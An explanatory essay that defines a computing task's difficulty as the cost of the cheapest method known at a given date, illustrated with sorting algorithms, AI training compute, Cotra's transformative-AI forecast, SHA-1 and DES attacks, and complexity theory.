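# Measuring the Difficulty of Computing Tasks Relative to Algorithmic Progress and Available Resources

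## Tasks, algorithms and the cost of computation

The difficulty of a computing task depends on when somebody attempts it. Programmers find methods that need less computation and chip makers sell cheaper machines, so a task that nobody can afford in one decade can become routine in the next. One can therefore define a task's difficulty at a given date as the cost of the cheapest solution known then, and forecast that people will do the task once somebody can afford it. The definition fits any computing task with a standard of success, such as sorting a list or beating a chess champion. The best-known example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020), a draft report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report applies this reasoning to a much vaguer task, building transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural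 or industrial revolution did.

### Two ways to sort a million numbers

An algorithm is a procedure, explicit enough for a machine to follow, that turns any valid input into the required output in a finite number of steps. Different algorithms for the same task can require very different amounts of computation, and sorting is the usual classroom example.

Insertion sort works through a list from left to right, moving each item left past every larger item before it. Many people sort a hand of cards this way. In a shuffled list, an item passes half of the items before it on average, so the item at position i needs about i/2 comparisons. Sorting n items therefore takes about n²/4 comparisons. The worst case is a list in reverse order, where every item passes all the items before it and the total doubles to about n²/2.

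Mergesort, which John von Neumann invented in 1945, cuts a list in half, sorts each half the same way, and then merges the sorted halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their front items. A million-item list shrinks to single items after about 20 halvings, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. For a list of n items, the merging at each level of halving takes at most n comparisons. The total is therefore at most about n log₂ n comparisons, where log₂ n is the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1.

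The formulas hold up in practice. In test runs from Princeton University's *Performance, with Sorting*, a set of lecture slides, insertion sort made 25 million comparisons on 10,000 random numbers, exactly the predicted figure. Mergesort made about 120,000 on a list of that length, against a predicted ceiling of 133,000. The slides also assume two machines, a laptop that makes ten million comparisons a second and a supercomputer that makes a trillion. Putting the formulas and the speeds together gives these times:

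| Job | Comparisons | Laptop | Supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million items, insertion sort | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 7 hours | 0.25 seconds |
| One million items, mergesort | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 seconds | 0.00002 seconds |
| One billion items, insertion sort | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 790 years | 3 days |
| One billion items, mergesort | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 50 minutes | 0.03 seconds |

With a million items, the supercomputer running the worse algorithm still finishes before the laptop running mergesort, but with a billion items it takes much longer. Mergesort's advantage over the worse algorithm grows from a factor of about 12,500 to about eight million, so how much it improved sorting depends on the length of the list.

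Counting comparisons leaves out overheads, which a skilled programmer can reduce, but reducing them makes little difference here. Lecture notes from Washington State University compare an efficiently written insertion sort on a supercomputer with an inefficiently written mergesort on a personal computer that is 100 times slower. The supercomputer takes 5.56 hours to sort a million numbers, while the personal computer takes 16.67 minutes.

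### Counting arithmetic and pricing it

The usual unit for work that consists mostly of arithmetic, as most AI does, is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. A FLOP count measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. In older work, "FLOPS" can mean either. "Compute" means the computation that a project uses or has available. The amounts are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten. For example, 10²⁶ FLOP is two orders of magnitude more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or 100 times as much.

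To turn FLOP into money, the research group Epoch AI uses this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, and it is limited because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI enters a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 customers were paying $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. If utilisation is 40 per cent, an hour yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and a dollar buys about 5 × 10¹⁷. A job of 10²⁴ FLOP then costs $1.9 million at the transaction price, or $2.5 million at the advertised one. The price of compute is therefore uncertain by almost a third, even for a standard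 chip in a single week.

The price of computation keeps falling. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years.

### What it costs to train a neural network

Von Neumann could write down the steps of mergesort, but nobody knows how to do the same for recognising a face or continuing a paragraph sensibly. Researchers instead use a computer to search for a program that does the task. The program is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters.

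The parameters start out random. During training, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network (a forward pass), measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It then repeats the process with the next batch. For a language model, the examples come from text, and the desired output is the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

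In a simple network, as Cotra explains, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per forward pass, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards to find how the parameters should change takes about another 4 FLOP, so training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Training a model with ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly $115,000 at the October rental price. The developer pays for this training compute once. Producing one token with the finished model takes a single forward pass, about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, and somebody pays for this inference compute at every use. The model would have to produce three trillion tokens before inference had used as much compute as training.

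Performance usually rises with training compute because compute allows a network to have more parameters, which can represent finer regularities, and to train on more examples, which give better evidence about what those parameters should be. The evidence that this works so dependably is empirical, and theory only partly explains it. In its 2022 guide to Cotra's method, Epoch AI adds the historical argument that researchers had proposed many of today's successful designs decades earlier, and that these became competitive only when enough compute arrived. This argument is suggestive, but it considers only the designs that succeeded, and nobody keeps a list of the old ideas that still failed with more compute.

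Developers have acted on this pattern. Epoch AI calculates that, since 2020, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. These figures are consistent with the one for chip prices, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2, and they imply that most of the growth came from higher spending rather than cheaper chips. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the formula above, renting the chips for that run would cost about $960 million. Owning them costs less. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, using estimates that include energy and hardware wear, puts the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars, up from less than one million a decade ago.

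### When the cost meets the budget

The forecast is the date when the falling cost of a task meets the largest budget that anyone would spend on it, which is rising. The cost falls because researchers find methods that need fewer FLOP and because each FLOP gets cheaper.

A hypothetical task that needs 10³⁰ FLOP with today's best methods would cost $1.9 trillion at the October 2026 price. If the largest available budget is $1 billion, the cost exceeds it by a factor of 1,900, or 3.3 orders of magnitude. Suppose that better methods halve the required FLOP every two years, that chip performance per dollar continues to grow by 49 per cent a year, and that the budget doubles every two years. Each year, better methods then close 0.15 orders of magnitude of the gap, cheaper chips 0.17 and bigger budgets 0.15. At the combined rate of 0.47 a year, the budget would cover the cost in about seven years.

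The estimated date is not very sensitive to errors in the task's FLOP requirement. If the task needs a thousand times more FLOP than assumed, the date slips by only about six years, because exponential trends cover each order of magnitude in the same amount of time. Errors in the trends matter more. If all three rates are half as fast as assumed, the wait doubles to fourteen years. The trends are also assumptions, and budgets in particular cannot keep doubling once they amount to a sizeable share of a national economy.

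The date a task becomes affordable can also differ from the date it is done. Cotra uses the date when a developer could afford to train a single transformative model as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, but told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the two dates could differ. Transformative AI could arrive earlier if several specialised models together had the same effect, or later if the right data and training environments were still missing when the compute became affordable.

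### Forecasts from the power of the brain

Long before anyone trained a large language model, people used the price of computers to predict when machine intelligence would arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the retina with robot vision programs that did a similar job. The programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it would take a computer running about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is some 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

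Moravec also considered cost. The best supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his figure, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to use one to imitate a single person when hiring a person cost less. He argued that machines with human abilities would make economic sense when the computers running them cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s based on the price trend.

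In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a similar date by counting the connections between neurons. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. His figure is 200 times Moravec's, but he thought even errors of several orders of magnitude would move the date by relatively few years.

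Cotra places Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, in the same tradition, but he doesn't fit it well. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) compared chips with brain cells and found the chips millions of times faster, but he didn't use the comparison to predict a date. According to Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power*, he thought computers were already powerful enough for AI, which would leave only the program to be found.

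The hardware half of these forecasts has held up well. An H100 at its peak performs nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second, about ten times Moravec's figure for the brain (his instructions and today's FLOP are only roughly comparable), and it rents for under $3 an hour. But Katja Grace (2015), a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, pointed out that if Moravec's estimate was right, and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. She calculated that, on his estimate, hardware equivalent to a brain had been cheaper than a worker paid $100 an hour since about 2009. Either the brain does far more computation than Moravec thought, or something besides running the program takes substantial resources.

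Both forecasters recognized the second possibility. Kurzweil called hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and went on to discuss the software. Moravec imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own processor, that would do the training and copy the results into every robot. But neither accounted for the computation that search would require when he predicted a date.

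Cotra thinks the older forecasts, which tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030, were too early because they counted the computing power needed to run a brain-like program but not the computation needed to find one. A single H100 at peak speed exceeds Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but it would need about 16,000 years to complete the training run for Grok 4. No one has a transformative model's training run to measure, so Cotra estimated the training compute by analogy with the brain and with evolution. Her estimates span about 22 orders of magnitude.

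## Difficulty as the cost of the cheapest known solution

The difficulty of a task T at a date t, written D(T, t), is the lowest cost at which somebody could do T with the methods known at t:

D(T, t) = min [p₁(t) × q₁(m) + p₂(t) × q₂(m) + …], over all methods m in K(t)

T includes a success threshold, so "sort this list correctly" is a task but "sort better" is not. K(t) is the set of known methods, which somebody could carry out at t without further discoveries. It excludes a method that would take a month of research to find, unless one widens the definition to allow for that research. For each method m, q₁(m) is the amount of the first resource, say FLOP, that m uses to reach the threshold, and p₁(t) is the price of that resource. The later terms do the same for any other resources counted. Counting only FLOP and setting its price to one gives D in FLOP instead of dollars.

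Suppose insertion sort was the only known sorting method before von Neumann invented mergesort in 1945. The difficulty of sorting a million shuffled numbers, measured in comparisons, would then have fallen from 2.5 × 10¹¹ in 1944 to 2 × 10⁷ in 1946.

Cotra's central quantity has the same form. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as the compute needed to train a transformative model "using only current knowledge". The post imagines that computers become a trillion times faster while ideas stay as they were in 2020. Cotra's best guess implied a probability of roughly 50 per cent that 10³⁵ FLOP would then be enough, while the post puts it at 90 per cent. The estimates differ despite the shared definition because nobody has a list of the methods in K(2020) that would work and the compute each would need.

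### Thresholds, reliability and prices

Small changes to the threshold can matter a great deal. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracks the compute needed to train an image classifier as good as AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. The threshold was 79.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, where an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. The lowest training compute known at each date, which is D counted in FLOP, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

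AlexNet had already reached 78.8 per cent accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the other 28 added 0.3 points. Hernandez and Brown note that if training had stopped after 62 passes, the measured fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet would have been 30-fold. Lowering the threshold by 0.3 points therefore reduces the measured progress over seven years by almost a third.

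A loose description can cover two tasks with quite different costs. SHA-1 is a hash function, which condenses any file into a short, 160-bit fingerprint. "Breaking" it means finding a collision, two different files with the same fingerprint. Leurent and Peyrin, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, put the cost of an ordinary collision at $11,000 on rented graphics processors (GPUs). In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker must start from two given beginnings and extend both until the fingerprints match. This kind is far more useful to a forger, and they put its cost at $45,000.

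The cost of a solution also depends on its reliability. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and success can be checked, the expected cost of a success is c/p. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), which reports on an open challenge to design quantum attacks on cryptography that use fewer resources, applies this correction to its scores, but the success rates are so close to one that the scores hardly change. If a method works half the time, its expected cost is 2c. Someone who needs a 99 per cent chance of success with it must allow for seven attempts, or ten for 99.9 per cent.

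All of this assumes that failures can be detected. Anyone can check a collision by computing two fingerprints. A bad translation of a poem is harder to spot, and running an unreliable translator ten times doesn't show which of the ten translations to keep. In that case, either D must include the resources used for checking, or the method itself must be more reliable.

The price list can change which method is cheapest. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes two Google designs for breaking the elliptic curve cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies. One uses up to 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive elementary operations. The other uses up to 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. If qubits and gates have separate prices, the second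 design is cheaper when a million gates cost more than 12.5 qubits. If the user instead pays for every qubit for as long as the computation runs, and running time is proportional to the number of gates, the cost is proportional to the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates, and the second design costs 6 per cent less.

Even for one attack, the cost depends on how the attacker obtains the hardware. Khairallah et al. (2021) estimate that the SHA-1 chosen-prefix attack costs $43,000 on rented GPUs, $26,000 on GPUs bought and used for three years, and between $1,600 and $32,100 on custom chips, depending on how fast the attacker wants the result. A value of D is therefore hard to interpret without the prices used to calculate it.

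### What follows from the definition

If prices stay fixed and no known method is forgotten, D never rises, because K(t) can only gain members and adding options cannot raise the smallest cost. D stays flat until somebody finds a cheaper method, then drops. When prices change, D can rise. Leurent and Peyrin paid $75,000 for the attack they priced at $45,000, partly because GPU rental prices, which follow cryptocurrency prices, were higher when they ran it, and partly because they wasted some time in preparation.

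D is also only an upper bound on the cost of the best possible method at the same prices, since that method may not be in K(t) yet. A demonstration that somebody can do a task for $1 million shows that it costs at most $1 million, but not how much less it could cost. On one model of GPU, the best ordinary collision attack on SHA-1 took the equivalent of 2^64.7 SHA-1 computations until Leurent and Peyrin reduced it to 2^61.2, about 11 times fewer. The old figure was the correct difficulty at its date, but anyone who had treated it as a safety margin would have overestimated the work an attack needed by that factor.

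The affordability date is the first time t at which D(T, t) ≤ B(t), where B(t) is the most anyone would spend on the task at time t. The definition uses the first such time because a price rise or a budget cut can make the task unaffordable again.

To separate the part of a fall that comes from knowledge from the part that comes from prices, write D(K, p) for the cost of the cheapest method in K at price list p. Between an early date 0 and a later date 1,

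D(K₀, p₀) ÷ D(K₁, p₁) = [D(K₀, p₀) ÷ D(K₁, p₀)] × [D(K₁, p₀) ÷ D(K₁, p₁)]

The first bracket is the gain from new methods at the old prices, and the second is the gain from new prices with the new methods. The order in which the two changes are applied doesn't matter with a single resource, but it can with several, because a method that uses fewer gates but more qubits is worth more when gates are expensive.

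The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American cipher standard of 1977, became breakable almost entirely because of the second bracket. Everybody knew from the start that an attacker could try all 2⁵⁶ keys. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a large network of computers did so in about five months in 1997. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for about $130,000 that needed 4.5 days on average, or some 90 billion keys a second. The SHA-1 improvement on a single model of GPU came entirely from the first bracket.

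Dollar figures often mix algorithmic progress with other savings. Hernandez and Brown cite a contest in which the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The drop reflects better methods, better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of each chip. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, therefore preferred to count FLOP when measuring algorithmic progress alone.

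### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. The task is to transcribe a national sound archive with at most one wrong word in a hundred, and compute is the only cost. Researchers know method A in Year 0, discover B in Year 4 and C in Year 8. The methods need 400, 100 and 40 units of compute, where a unit is 10²⁴ FLOP. A unit costs $1 million in Year 0 and its price halves every two years. The archive's budget starts at $1 million and grows by $0.5 million every two years.

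| Year | Price per unit | Cheapest known method | Difficulty | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | A (400 units) | $400 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $0.5 million | A (400 units) | $200 million | $1.5 million |
| 4 | $0.25 million | B (100 units) | $25 million | $2 million |
| 6 | $0.125 million | B (100 units) | $12.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 8 | $0.0625 million | C (40 units) | $2.5 million | $3 million |

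The affordability date is Year 8. By then the difficulty has fallen 160-fold, tenfold from better methods (400 units to 40) and sixteenfold from cheaper compute. Without C, the affordability date would be Year 10, when B costs $3.1 million and the budget is $3.5 million. With A alone, it would be Year 14. If the price of compute had stayed at its Year 0 level, C would cost $40 million, which the budget would not reach until Year 156.

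### A forecast that somebody made

In October 2012, Jesse Walker, a cryptographer at Intel, estimated when an ordinary SHA-1 collision would become affordable. The security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted the calculation in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* The best attack Walker knew of took 2⁶⁰ SHA-1 operations, at 2¹⁴ processor cycles each, for a total of 2⁷⁴ cycles. A server supplied 2⁶¹ cycles a year, so the attack needed 2¹³ server-years, which cost $2.77 million at $350 per server-year. Assuming the same attack and rental fee, and servers that doubled in speed every 18 months, he projected costs of $700,000 by 2015, $173,000 by 2018 and $43,000 by 2021. He concluded that a crime syndicate could afford a collision by 2018 and a university research project by 2021.

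One reader pointed out that an efficient program needs about 2⁸ cycles per operation, which would cut every figure by a factor of 64. Another objected that the servers Amazon rented at that price were about a tenth as powerful as the one Walker had described, which would raise the figures about tenfold. Together the two corrections bring the 2012 cost down to roughly $430,000.

The first public collision came in 2017. By about the start of 2020, a collision cost $11,000, compared with about $69,000 on Walker's trend, and Leurent and Peyrin considered that price affordable for academic researchers. Without their improvements, an attack on the same rented GPUs would have cost about $125,000. New methods, which Walker had deliberately left out of his projection, therefore made collisions affordable for universities sooner than he projected. He had warned that they would, and that GPUs and custom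 hardware might do the same.

### What counts as known

Walker could take his method from the published literature. Other methods are harder to date, and the word "known" has to do more work.

It is hard to decide whether a published method counts as known if nobody has run it. Researchers described an attack on SHA-1 in 2004, thirteen years before anyone could afford to produce a collision. It seems right to count a method as known when only a lack of money prevents people from running it, but the computation it requires is then an estimate. For the chosen-prefix attack, published estimates ranged from 2^66.9 to 2^69.4 operations, nearly a sixfold difference, before Leurent and Peyrin improved the attack and ran it. The method can also have a gap. In the 2017 computation, the first design for the second half of the attack turned out to have no solution in its opening steps, and the researchers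 had to devise a repair. Strictly, their method was not in K(t) until they had done so, although nobody could have known that from the earlier papers.

Methods can also drop out of K(t). The fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, needs about n log₂ n steps for n measurements, while the direct calculation needs about n². For 1,024 measurements, that is roughly 10,000 steps instead of a million. Carl Friedrich Gauss had the method in the early nineteenth century. A review of *Gauss and the history of the fast Fourier transform* puts almost a hundred years between the publication of his algorithm and its modern rediscovery by Cooley and Tukey. A historian had pointed it out in 1904, to little effect. Gauss's work was in libraries throughout, so the method was lost only if finding and recognising it there counts as a further discovery. It surely does for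 an engineer who had no reason to look in Gauss's collected works, and who therefore faced a difficulty about a hundred times higher than necessary for 1,024 measurements.

A method belongs in K(t) if people can repeat its result, even if nobody can explain why it works. EfficientNet-b0, the network that set the 44-fold record in 2019, came partly from architecture search, in which a computer tries many network designs and keeps those that do well. (The record counts only the final training run, not the compute used for the search.) Anyone with the recipe can repeat the result without knowing why this design beats similar ones. The lack of an explanation starts to matter when the task changes, because nobody can then tell which parts of the recipe to keep.

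Some methods are known only to people who keep them secret. In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference spreads. The secret key cancels out of the difference between the two inputs to a given step of the cipher, so some patterns of differences are more likely than others, and those patterns reveal parts of the key. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, by Biham and Shamir, presented this as a new type of attack, and the first open publication of the method dates from 1990. But *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) reports that IBM's designers knew the method by 1974. It says they kept it secret after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), because it worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have given up an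 advantage the United States held.

Coppersmith was one of those designers and says openly that he has strong opinions about DES, but the cipher's design supports his account. Its internal tables follow rules that weaken this attack, and outsiders had reverse-engineered several of those rules before he published them. For about sixteen years, then, the difficulty of breaking certain other ciphers was lower for IBM and the NSA than for everybody else.

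### Known to whom?

The definition must therefore specify whose knowledge counts. Let K_a(t) denote the methods that actor a could carry out at time t, and D_a(T, t) the minimum cost of task T using those methods. Every competent actor can use published methods, so at equal prices D_a is never higher than the public minimum, the lowest cost using published methods alone, and may be much lower. The public minimum can overstate the difficulty for whoever knows most, and outsiders usually cannot tell by how much.

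In 2026 Google tried to close part of this gap. Craig Gidney, a Google researcher, had found a way to cut the resources needed for quantum attacks on elliptic curves tenfold a year before writing *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026). Colleagues questioned whether publishing it was wise, and they settled on publishing the resource requirements without the method. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) contains a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that Google has a circuit meeting those requirements without revealing the circuit itself. The circuit uses at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million resource-intensive gates, and it correctly performs point addition, the step the attack repeats, on 9,024 test inputs. The circuit's digital fingerprint determines the inputs, so its designers could not simply pick easy ones.

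From March 2026, outsiders thus had an upper bound on Google's D but could not achieve it themselves. This changed two months later, when Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, published a design with about 1.5 per cent more qubits and 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer gates than Google's. By September, *ECDSA.Fail* had a public design with 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million gates, although the counting conventions differ somewhat.

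Gidney had expected the secret to leak. The same multiplication trick was in an earlier Google paper on another subject, and people look harder for a solution when they know one exists. His secret lasted about a year and IBM's about sixteen, so we can't correct the publicly known figure by assuming a standard lag. These cases also exclude any secrets that haven't come out.

For language models, the gap between developers is wide but harder to interpret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. It found that some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others, after allowing for training compute and release date. The lowest compute that reached a modest fixed score fell 50-fold among major developers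 and nearly 8,000-fold when small ones were included, so the measured fall in difficulty depends on which developers are counted.

Secret knowledge does not explain all of that spread. Mertens and colleagues found 40-fold differences in efficiency between models from the same firm, which they could not explain from their data. Some of this may come from specialised tuning for the kind of question on the test, and some from the help of larger "teacher" models whose training compute is not counted. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance, so a developer with ordinary methods and a large budget may solve the most demanding tasks before one with better methods and little money.

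A forecaster therefore has to match each actor's knowledge with that actor's own budget. Suppose, in the invented example, that a private laboratory discovers method C in Year 8 and keeps it secret. The archive still has only method B and must wait until Year 10. The laboratory can do the job in Year 8 if it has the archive's budget, but must wait until Year 10 if it has half that budget. In the second case, the laboratory finishes two years earlier than it would have with B, but no earlier than the archive. Combining the best method anyone has with the largest budget anyone has gives the earliest possible date, which may be too early if no single actor has both.

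## How this measure differs from computational complexity and from search effort

Complexity theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how the resources needed to solve it grow with input size, using the best algorithm that exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Researchers in algorithmic information theory count the effort of finding a program as well as running it. D(T, t) is narrower than either measure because it covers the resources needed for one job at one date, using the methods available then.

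### Growth rates and actual costs

Theorists use O-notation to describe how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of its input. An algorithm runs in O(n²) time if, for large enough n, it takes at most some constant multiple of n² steps on any input of size n. Insertion sort is O(n²) and mergesort is O(n log n), however well somebody programs them. The complexity class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning O(nᵏ) for a fixed k. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding one seems to take far longer.

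3-SAT is the standard example of a problem in NP. The input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition names up to three variables and holds if at least one of them has the value the condition specifies for it. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values makes every condition hold. Trying all the assignments takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes an algorithm from 1985 that takes about φⁿ steps, where φ is the golden ratio, roughly 1.618. With 100 variables and 10¹⁵ steps a second, trying all the assignments would take 40 million years, and the 1985 algorithm would take about nine days.

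A better growth rate can also make no practical difference. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a 3-SAT algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the assumption that every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from OpenAI's parameters that its algorithm runs an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions). No computer could store a larger input, so the discovery did not change D(T, t) for any formula that anyone could write down. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL, the standard method in practical solvers.

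Theorists call such algorithms galactic, and several appeared in 2026. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given integers add up to zero. A simple algorithm solves it in O(n²) time. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity by Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch, reports that Anthropic has an algorithm that takes O(n^1.9992) time. For a billion integers, the new formula gives 1.6 per cent fewer steps than the old one. If the new algorithm's constant factor is even 2 per cent larger, the saving disappears. The new formula halves the number of steps only when n reaches about 2^1250.

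O-notation also hides important savings. Leurent and Peyrin cut the computation needed to find a SHA-1 collision by a factor of about eleven, but SHA-1 fingerprints always have 160 bits, so there is no n to grow. Every algorithm for a task of fixed size takes O(1) time. Chess also has a fixed size, so theorists have to generalise it to boards of n by n squares before they can assign it a complexity class.

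### The worst input and the one at hand

Complexity theorists usually count steps on the worst input of each size. Insertion sort needs about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons for a million numbers in reverse order but only 999,999 if the list is already sorted. For someone whose lists are nearly in order, it needs far fewer comparisons than in the worst case. D(T, t) can describe either situation if the definition of T specifies which inputs the method must handle and how often it may fail.

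The difference is especially large for 3-SAT, which is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has such an algorithm, yet engineers routinely use CDCL solvers on large formulas from chip design checks, because those formulas have structure that the worst cases lack. A problem's NP-completeness therefore doesn't determine how much computation a particular formula requires.

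### The program that prints the answer

For a single input, the best algorithm that exists is always trivial. *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?* (Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter) gives the example of finding the x between −1 and 1 that maximizes 3x² + x. The answer is 1, so the program "print 1" solves it. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) makes the same point with division. The program "print 2" solves both 6 ÷ 3 and 1252 ÷ 626, although anyone doing the division would find the second harder.

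Complexity theorists avoid this trick by requiring one algorithm to handle infinitely many inputs, which no finite table of answers can do. But people often want to measure the difficulty of a single task, and then only the word "known" excludes the trick. A program that printed two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint existed, in the mathematical sense, long before researchers found such a pair in 2017. If K(t) included every method that exists, the difficulty of finding a SHA-1 collision would always have been the computation needed to print two files.

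The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway addressed this problem in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2006). There are more possible files than fingerprints, so every hash function has collisions, and for each collision there is a short program that prints it. An efficient algorithm for finding a collision therefore exists for any fixed hash function, but users are protected because no human can write it down. Theorists had usually avoided this problem by defining security for a large family of functions, from which a random key picks one, but hash functions like SHA-1 have no key. Rogaway proposed stating theorems as explicit recipes that turn any attack on a protocol into a collision for the hash function inside it, so anyone who knew how to break the protocol would also know how to find a collision.

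This approach doesn't require a definition of "known", but it shows only that breaking the protocol is about as hard as finding a collision, not how much computation either takes. A forecaster needs to estimate that computation, and so has to decide which methods people know.

Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange showed in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013) that the problem affects much more than hash functions. The best ordinary attack on a standard 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2^128 steps. Another attack takes about 2^85, but it relies on a table of precomputed values inside the program, and computing that table would take about 2^170 steps, so no attacker would gain from it. Yet a definition of security that counts only running time makes the curve look 2^43 times weaker than it is. One can repair the definition by excluding programs that nobody can write down, as D(T, t) does,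 or by counting the work of producing them.

### What lower bounds add

Only a proof about all methods, including undiscovered ones, can show that a task requires at least a certain amount of computing resources. Such proofs, called lower bounds, are complexity theory's main contribution to forecasting D.

Sorting has an unusually tight lower bound. A list of n items can arrive in n! different orders, and each comparison at best halves the number of orders still possible, so sorting by comparison needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons. For a million items that is 18.5 million, while mergesort needs at most about 20 million, so no future comparison method can reduce mergesort's figure by more than about 7 per cent. The bound does not apply to methods that sort without comparing items, such as sorting numbers by their digits.

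Matrix multiplication takes up most of the work in a neural network. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports OpenAI's November 2026 proof that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, against a trillion for the schoolbook method, so better methods can reduce the number of multiplications at most 2,000-fold. This bound has a loophole too, because it covers procedures built from the four arithmetic operations, and nobody has proved it for methods that manipulate individual bits.

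Some lower bounds don't give a number of operations for any particular input size. Anthropic and OpenAI proved in the same month that computing the permanent (a relative of the determinant) of an n-by-n matrix takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's bound as exponential in some multiple of (log n)^(4/3), while the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps. Because the multiple is unspecified, we can't use the bound to calculate how many operations a 50-by-50 matrix needs.

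Most lower bounds are conditional. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so theorists show that a problem is hard if P ≠ NP, or if some stronger assumption holds. Aaronson puts his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 per cent, but some of the stronger assumptions have turned out to be false. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) judged that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. One of its examples was a strengthened form of ETH, which implied that nobody could substantially improve on quadratic time for computing edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. Both forms of ETH were disproved ten years later. Three of the four favourite assumptions that Gasarch lists were disproved in about a month.

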